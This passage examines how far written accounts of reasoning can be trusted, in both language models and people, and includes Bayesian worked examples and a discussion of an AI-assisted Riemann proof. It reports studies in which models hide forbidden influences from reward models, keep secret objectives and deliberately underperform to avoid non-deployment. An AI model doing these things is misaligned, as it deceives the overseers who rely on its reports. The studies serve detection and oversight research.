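Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. A model might work out the answer in writing, or it might settle on the answer at once and write plausible steps to go with it. If both answers are right, both outputs earn the same reward. The reward therefore favors the first approach only if working out the answer in writing makes it more likely to be correct.

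Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on its reasoning. Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they stopped the reasoning partway and checked the model's confidence in its final answer, but they combined the results into a single score:

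$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of pieces of text in the reasoning, $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ pieces, and $p_T$ is the probability after all of them. JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model is as confident at the start as at the end, the score is close to 0.

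Training made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and ended below 0.1 on 18. Causal importance reliably rose only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suspected the model could solve many of the other puzzles without written reasoning, and tested this by training it to answer directly. On puzzles where the written reasoning had ended up with little causal importance, the model that answered directly did about as well or better.

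They also tested whether the reasoning contained enough information for a reader. They removed the answer from each chain and gave the rest to another model, with and without the question. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the chain was clear enough to stand alone. This measure fell on 17 puzzles. On geometry problems, training tended to produce concrete calculations that another model could follow. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, the reasoning often shrank to a vague plan even as the answers improved.

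Yu and colleagues raised both measures by first training the model on a small set of good worked examples, or by adding the measures to the reward. The second method did not reduce accuracy. But a model rewarded for high scores should score higher, so the higher scores are weaker evidence than an improvement on another test of faithfulness would be. Reasoning can also affect an answer without describing the answer's causes, as when distilled models reached a suggested answer through their reasoning but never mentioned the suggestion.

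*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three methods for improving faithfulness directly: giving the model examples, training it further and altering its internal activity. All three produced only small improvements that did not carry over to other tests.

### Rewarding an account that sounds right

For many requests, no program can check the answer, so developers use a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. The reward model receives only the text, so it can score an explanation that sounds proper above one that is true, much as a journal's referee may prefer a tidy history of an experiment.

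Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told the model not to use them. A reward model gave high scores to correct answers, but lower ones if the explanation disclosed use of the book. When the researchers generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of explanations that disclosed use of the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent.

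Most of that gain did not come from the book. When the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, picking the highest score also improved accuracy. The benefit of having the relevant solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15 percentage points, so the selected answers relied on the book no more than before, but the explanations still almost never mentioned it.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence that the reward made accounts worse. The model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people with various jobs, without relying on stereotypes. Picking the response that the reward model scored highest increased the effect of naming the job from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but admissions that the job had influenced the choice rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. Ferreira and colleagues then trained models on the reward model's preferences. In 7 of 8 comparisons,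 the forbidden information had more effect after training, without a matching rise in admissions. More generally, penalizing what a model writes can teach it to leave something out of its written reasoning while still doing it.

Ferreira and colleagues proposed giving the reward model data on whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information, so that it could penalize explanations that denied an influence the experiment had found. This reduced misleading explanations in both settings. The remedy is promising because it gives the reward model evidence from outside the text, but it works only if researchers know which influence to look for.

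### Asking people how instead of why

A skilled interviewer may help people give better accounts. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with photographs of faces on 30 students and switched three of each student's choices. For two of these, they showed the wrong photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original experiment. For the third, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student at length before the student turned it over.

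In the long interview, the interviewer asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, picture both faces again and describe what happened step by step. The interviewer asked how the student had looked at the faces and what came next, but never why they had chosen one. If a student started to explain in general terms, the interviewer led them back to the particular choice. The whole process took 17 to 45 minutes.

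| When the student noticed the switch | After the guided interview | After the ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 32% | 10% |
| Later, and identified it clearly | 36% | 8% |
| Later, with less certainty or more help | 12% | 15% |
| Never | 20% | 67% |

Overall, students noticed 80 percent of the switches after a guided interview and 33 percent otherwise. The researchers knew which photographs they had switched, so they could check independently whether a student was right. But the interviewer also knew and might have unintentionally given something away. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but transcripts do not capture every look or gesture. Grassi and colleagues found that people can also notice a switch and say nothing, and a long conversation may have made students more willing to speak up.

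Noticing the switch also shows only that someone remembers the face, not that they can explain why they preferred it. The interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the photographs, which could have helped them recognize the wrong one even if they didn't know what had determined their choice. The students who missed the switch after a guided interview had all described choosing by the feeling a face gave them, whereas most of those who noticed it had compared features. This suggests that a clear mental picture of the face helped students notice the switch.

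The guided accounts averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the others, and contained more about what the students had done. Three of the especially detailed and consistent accounts came from students who missed the switch, although Petitmengin and colleagues treat detail and consistency as signs that an account is authentic. The time students took to choose was a better check, and it supports one broad feature of the accounts. Choices that students described as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and choices they described as difficult had taken 4.5 seconds. The researchers suggested recording eye movements to test finer details, such as which face a student looked at first, but they did not do so.

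The method may also depend on the interviewer. In *First-person access to decision-making using micro-phenomenological self-inquiry* (2020), Schnitzler, Edelhäuser and colleagues gave untrained people a written guide for questioning themselves, and did not reproduce the earlier result. They suggest that the guide was ineffective, that people need training to use it, or that the original study had a weakness. In *The phenomenology of attentional control* (2024), Sparby, Cysarz and colleagues support such methods but call the evidence that anyone can make these reports more reliable "scarce".

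### Fixing the record first

A dated plan or automatic log gives readers an independent check on the final account. The benefit measured so far is mainly to readers. For example, Luo and colleagues' AI auditor judged research projects more accurately when given logs and code.

It is less clear that a plan makes the author's account more accurate. Authors who preregistered often departed from their plans, but the studies that found this did not compare similar projects with and without plans, so they cannot show whether these authors would have reported even less faithfully without a plan. A plan can show that a hypothesis came before the data, but usually not where the hypothesis came from.

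### Training models to admit what they did

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question and then said whether its answer was true. Half the answers were false, so the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. The researchers then gave it longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite their much higher cost, and told it not to reveal the objective.

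Researchers asked a model, before and after training, whether it had a secret objective. They scored its answers using F1, which combines the share of real objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true; a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0 before training, because it never admitted an objective, and 0.98 afterwards. The trained model made false admissions at most 1 percent of the time, so it was roughly 100 times as likely to admit a secret objective when it had one as when it did not.

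Li and colleagues knew which instructions they had given, so they could tell that the model's reports had become more accurate and not just more candid in tone. But the model was reporting those instructions, whether or not it had followed them. It could find them in the text it was processing, whereas the cause of an ordinary answer may not appear there.

The model was less reliable about the content of the objective, revealing between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. Li and colleagues suggest asking repeatedly and accepting the details that appear in most answers, but this works only if the errors vary. In one task, an untrained model with a harmless cover story gave that story 72 percent of the time after the researchers inserted an admission into its earlier replies. A majority vote would then usually pick the false objective because the model repeats the same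 error, as a scientist can when retelling a story.

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's honesty separately from its answers. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a confession, a report listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it did. The model earns a reward if the confession is honest, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

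A grader still has to judge whether the confession is honest, and the model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. If a false denial fools the grader half the time and an honest confession passes more often than that, honesty earns more reward on average. They tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to label sentences with false word counts, which made the grader worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

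A broken word limit is easy to verify once someone points it out, but the cause of an answer is much harder to verify, so the argument may not extend to causes. Training generally made models more likely to admit misconduct, but admissions appeared to decline on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit.

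Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chains of thought as evidence of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Monitors given the confession often did worse than those given the chain of thought, although adding a confession sometimes helped. This is not surprising, since the confession training was aimed at misconduct. Training can also improve reports of causes. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their decision weights more accurately, but the researchers had to know the correct weights first.

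## Weighing a report: three worked examples

Someone judging a single report usually can't run an experiment on it. But they can use rates that researchers have measured on similar reports, fill the gaps with assumptions, and check how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions.

### A model that does not mention a cue

A user includes a colleague's opinion in a question, and a language model gives the answer the colleague favored. Did the opinion drive the answer? Assume a 30 percent probability that it did, before the user reads the model's reasoning. Assume also that the reasoning mentions the opinion in 25 percent of cases where it drove the answer, and in 1 percent of cases where it did not. In 1,000 such cases, the user would see:

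| | Opinion mentioned | Opinion not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drove the answer | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| It did not | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

The two probabilities follow from the columns:

$$P(\text{drove} \mid \text{mention}) = \frac{75}{82} \approx 0.91 \qquad P(\text{drove} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{225}{918} \approx 0.245$$

A mention raises the probability from 30 to about 91 percent, but silence lowers it only to about 24.5 percent. The likelihood ratio of a mention is 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. For silence it is 0.75 / 0.99, or about 0.76, because the model usually omits the opinion whether or not it mattered.

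The value of silence depends mostly on the mention rate, the share of cue-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the cue. The next table keeps the other two assumptions and borrows mention rates from the experiments with planted hints:

| Mention rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Upper limit for DeepSeek-R1 with helpful hints | 46.2% | 29.8% |
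| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.5% | 24.5% |
| 39.7% | Seed-1.6-Flash | 94.4% | 20.7% |
| 69.7% | Twelve models, five kinds of hint | 96.8% | 11.6% |
| 89.9% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.5% | 4.2% |

The highest rate makes silence good evidence that the opinion did not matter, but that rate comes from blunt hints that favored wrong answers. A colleague's opinion is often right, so it is more like a helpful hint, and the user learns almost nothing from silence about a helpful hint. Using the rate from the wrong experiment could therefore lower the result from about 30 percent to 4 percent.

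The probability that the hint influenced the answer also depends on which text the user has read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, about 33 percent of the final answers mentioned the hint, and in 88 percent of cases either the answer or the chain of thought did. On the same assumptions, the probability is 22.5 percent if the user has read only the answer and it doesn't mention the hint, and 4.9 percent if the user has read both and neither mentions it.

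The rate of false acknowledgments, which researchers have seldom measured, affects the weight of a mention more than the weight of silence. If the model mentions the opinion in 10 percent of the cases where it had no effect, instead of 1 percent, the probability that the opinion had an effect falls from 91.5 to 51.7 percent after a mention, but rises only from 24.5 to 26.3 percent after silence.

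The weakest assumption is the 30 percent, and the user can replace it by asking the question many times with and without the opinion. Suppose the results match those for Qwen3-1.7B, which gave the suggested answer 95 percent of the time with the hint and 37 percent without it. If the hint never talked the model out of that answer, the share of matching answers it caused is:

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.37}{0.95} \approx 0.61$$

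With the original rates of 25 and 1 percent, the silence lowers the probability from 61 to 54 percent. The reruns raised the estimate much more than the silence lowered it. A user who considered only the missing mention would have been reassured.

### A discovery recalled after thirty years

Imagine a retired chemist who found, thirty years ago, that traces of iron speed up a certain reaction. She says she realized this in the first week of March. She also says that one flask had given an unusually high yield before she thought of iron, and that the idea came to her while she was looking at a rusty garden gate.

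Her notebook survives except for four weeks in March. An entry from late February records the high yield and the word "repeat", but does not mention iron. The first entry after the gap begins a planned series of tests with measured amounts of iron.

A historian should judge the three claims separately. The calculation multiplies the odds of each claim by a likelihood ratio for her recollection and another for the notebook. All the numbers are assumptions:

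| Claim | Probability beforehand | Ratio for the recollection | Ratio for the notebook | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had the idea in the first week of March | 25% | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| The high yield came before the idea | 50% | 2 | 10 | 95% |
| The idea came from the garden gate | 5% | 2 | 1 | 10% |

Her memory gets the same ratio in every row, so the final probabilities differ for other reasons.

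The notebook narrows the date to four weeks but doesn't show which one, so the chemist's claim that it was the first week starts at 25 percent. The historian can confidently write "in March" but should attribute "the first week" to the chemist. If the exact week matters, perhaps because another laboratory claims to have been first, a dated order for iron salts would be more useful than another interview.

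The notebook is much better evidence of the sequence. If she had suspected iron in February, she would probably have mentioned it beside the surprising result, so in the table, an entry that omits it is assumed to be ten times as likely if the yield came first. Starting from even odds, the odds that the yield came first become 1 × 2 × 10 = 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

That calculation treats her memory and the notebook as separate evidence. If she reread the notebook before the interview, she may only be repeating the February entry, and her recollection should get a ratio of 1. The probability then falls to 91 percent, a small change because most of the support came from the entry. Hans Krebs's account of his ornithine experiment avoids this problem because he published it five years before he recovered his notebook.

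The scientist's claim that a garden gate gave her the hypothesis starts with a low probability because, as Dunbar's tapes of laboratory meetings suggest, scientists seldom get hypotheses from such distant comparisons. Her notebook doesn't mention the gate, but that hardly counts against her, since scientists rarely write down where an idea came from. Still, only her memory supports the claim, and a rusty gate is the kind of detail that makes a story worth repeating. To bring the claim to even odds, the historian would need another piece of evidence that is 9.5 times as likely if the story is true as if it is false, such as a letter from that spring that mentions the gate.

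Now suppose the chemist gave the same sequence of events in an interview ten years earlier. Counting the two tellings as independent, for a combined ratio of 4, would be a mistake, so the historian has to judge the second in light of the first:

$$\text{ratio of the second telling} = \frac{P(\text{second telling} \mid \text{first telling, claim true})}{P(\text{second telling} \mid \text{first telling, claim false})}$$

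Assume that nine times out of ten she repeats the established version from habit, and otherwise she consults her memory afresh. Assume also that a fresh attempt produces this sequence 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent if it is false, which gives the original ratio of 2. The second telling then has a ratio of:

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.98}{0.94} \approx 1.04$$

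Her two tellings together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Without the notebook, they would raise the probability of her sequence from 50 to 68 percent, whereas two independent witnesses would raise it to 80. A former assistant who tells the same story adds as much as an independent witness only if the assistant saw the events and did not learn the story from her.

The same mistake is possible with a model. If a user asks it for ten accounts and none mentions the colleague's opinion, multiplying by 0.76 ten times would reduce the probability from 30 percent to less than 3. But some models almost never mention certain cues, however often researchers ask, so ten accounts from such a model that omit the opinion are no more informative than one.

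### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Andreas Maier, 2026), the release consisted of a four-page note, rather than an ordinary paper, and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

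The theorem does not depend on anyone's account of the discovery. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted them. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

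These checks would have given the same results whether Alpöge or Claude had the main idea, and whether the work took six weeks or six years, so they are not evidence for one account of the discovery over another.

They also do not explain the mathematics. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A reader can therefore be certain of the result without knowing how its discoverers reached it or being able to follow the argument.

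### What Alpöge and Claude have said about the discovery

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of a joint effort. Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives one specific example of Claude's contribution. The argument adapts an older proof of a related theorem. That proof relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Claude suggested imitating this with a chain of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links.

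Claude's published contribution to the story is a rough timeline from 6 October to 16 November, which Alpöge says it produced after a thorough search. He adds that where Claude was the expert, he is partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary and may have to correct it, so those parts of his account don't independently confirm Claude's. The timeline would be good evidence if Claude copied the dates from saved conversations, but it could be a post hoc reconstruction if Claude inferred them from the finished argument.

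The public record of the discovery is thin. The note and the code do not include Alpöge's conversations with Claude or a log of the work, and the code contains no comments. Rubinstein has published a dated log, but it covers his checking of the finished proof.

Anthropic released more about an earlier attempt. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. The company published Claude's paper, a shorter note for experts, a Lean proof and a description of how Claude approached the problem. That description is also a process report, so it would need the same checks.

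Commentators have made stronger claims about the November proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that the work took months of extensive human guidance and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that also describes months of expert-guided work.

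Claude's timeline covers only 41 days, and Mowshowitz identifies its first entry as a result that OpenAI had announced. Alpöge mentions working with Claude over "recent months", so the two versions are compatible if Alpöge and Claude spent the earlier months on related problems. But a reader can't tell how much of any earlier work led to the proof.

Several articles that agree may all rely on one source. Marcus, Maier and Torres all gave the length of the written proof as more than 250,000 pages because they were repeating Alpöge's statement. Three days after the announcement, Alpöge called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The three writers' agreement about human guidance deserves similar caution if it also goes back to Alpöge.

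Alpöge has reasons both to overstate and to understate Claude's contribution. Anthropic employs him, and its shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, so he had a possible motive to emphasize what Claude did, though he rejects a cynical reading of the timing. But he also gives up some credit of his own by attributing much of the most famous proof in the field to Claude. He says he has not mastered large parts of the argument, an admission he is unlikely to have invented. His broad claim that Claude supplied much of the later mathematics is therefore easier to believe than any exact division of the ideas between them.

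### Records that would test the story

Different claims about the discovery require different records:

| Claim | Record or test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting | All their dated conversations, including abandoned ones | Claude proposed the setting first |
| Claude suggested the chain of about √*X* theta lifts | The conversation, documents Claude had read, and its written reasoning at that point | Alpöge or one of the documents had already suggested it |
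| The main work took place between 6 October and 16 November | Saved versions of the Lean files, drafts and messages to colleagues | Later steps of the argument appear in files from before October |
| Claude could not have done it alone | Repeated attempts by a saved copy of the same model, without Alpöge's help | One of the attempts succeeds |

The conversations would have to be complete. If Anthropic published only the exchanges in which Claude had a striking idea, readers would face the same problem as with Millikan's selected oil drops. Even a complete set would miss what Alpöge worked out on paper or while walking. It would show who first wrote an idea down, but not whether an earlier remark by the other had prompted it.

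Alpöge says everything came together late on a Sunday night and that he then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The last date in the timeline, 16 November, was a Monday. This small discrepancy would be explained if the work ended around midnight, which the time on the message could confirm.

Testing whether Claude could have worked alone requires a saved copy of the model, because newer models may have learned about the proof from their training text. The copy would also need to have no internet access. A success would refute Marcus's claim about what AI can do, but it would not show that Alpöge's guidance was unimportant in the actual work. A few failures would support Marcus only weakly, since Claude might succeed on a later attempt. The August attempt is even weaker evidence, because it may have involved a different version of the model.

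The Lean code can be used to check whether the finished proof contains the ingredients Alpöge describes, but it doesn't record who supplied them or when. Later explanations will be even less useful as evidence of how the proof was found. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems and checked a shortened proof that appeared on 25 November. A simpler proof helps mathematicians understand the theorem, but it may leave out the detours Alpöge and Claude took to reach it.

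A written explanation can also differ from the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying another AI result, on the equations of fluid flow, did not match the written proof. Anyone using a written guide to reconstruct the history of the Riemann proof should therefore first check that it describes the same argument as the code.

### Which checks to make first

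The cheapest checks should come first, since their results show whether an expensive one is worthwhile:

1. **Decide whether the history matters.** Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on the Lean checks and ignore the story of its discovery. A patient may likewise gain more from a second opinion than from an investigation of how a model reached its diagnosis.
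2. **Separate the claims and find out how the report arose.** This takes a few questions about when the person gave the account, what it was for, how often they had told it and what they had read beforehand. An interviewer should ask what happened next before suggesting any possible cause.
3. **Look for a record from the time.** A software log may take minutes to search. A scientist's notebook may take years to find, and some claims will not be in it.
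4. **Change the suspected cause.** With a language model, a user can repeat the question with and without it. A person remembers the first attempt, so researchers need separate groups and learn about the group instead of one individual.
5. **Change the written reasoning.** This needs a model that lets the user replace its chain of thought. It also takes some skill, because the model may notice the edit and correct it.
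6. **Measure the computation.** Researchers need access to the model's internal activity and an hour or two of a trained person's time for each diagram, and they often get no clear answer.
7. **Compare the reporter with an observer.** This requires many choices and usually a group of paid observers. It shows how far to trust a type of report, so it is rarely worth the cost for a single one.

The number of runs needed for the fourth check depends on the size of the effect. Twenty runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a change from 37 to 95 percent, but detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent reliably would take roughly 400 of each.

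The order of the checks can change when a later one is unusually easy. For example, an AI company's staff may be able to examine a model's internal activity sooner than they can find a missing log. It also makes sense to stop checking once no likely result would change the decision. A user who would reject an answer with even a 5 percent chance that a colleague's opinion had driven it does not need to find out whether the chance is 25 or 60 percent.

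Sometimes none of these checks is possible, for example because the notebook is lost or the company has withdrawn the model. The reader can then repeat the calculation with a range of plausible ratios. If a claim starts at a probability of 30 percent, a ratio of 1 leaves it there and a ratio of 3 raises it to 56 percent. If the decision would be the same at both probabilities, it does not depend on the report. Otherwise, the reader should say that the evidence is inconclusive and choose the option that would do less harm if the report were false.

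The reader can still judge whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. A historian can write "she recalled that the idea came from a gate" without asserting that it did.

It also helps to save the exact wording of the report, its date and the question that prompted it, along with the full prompt, model version and settings if the report came from a language model. Saving these takes little effort when the report is new, and someone who later finds a notebook or gains access to the model will need them.
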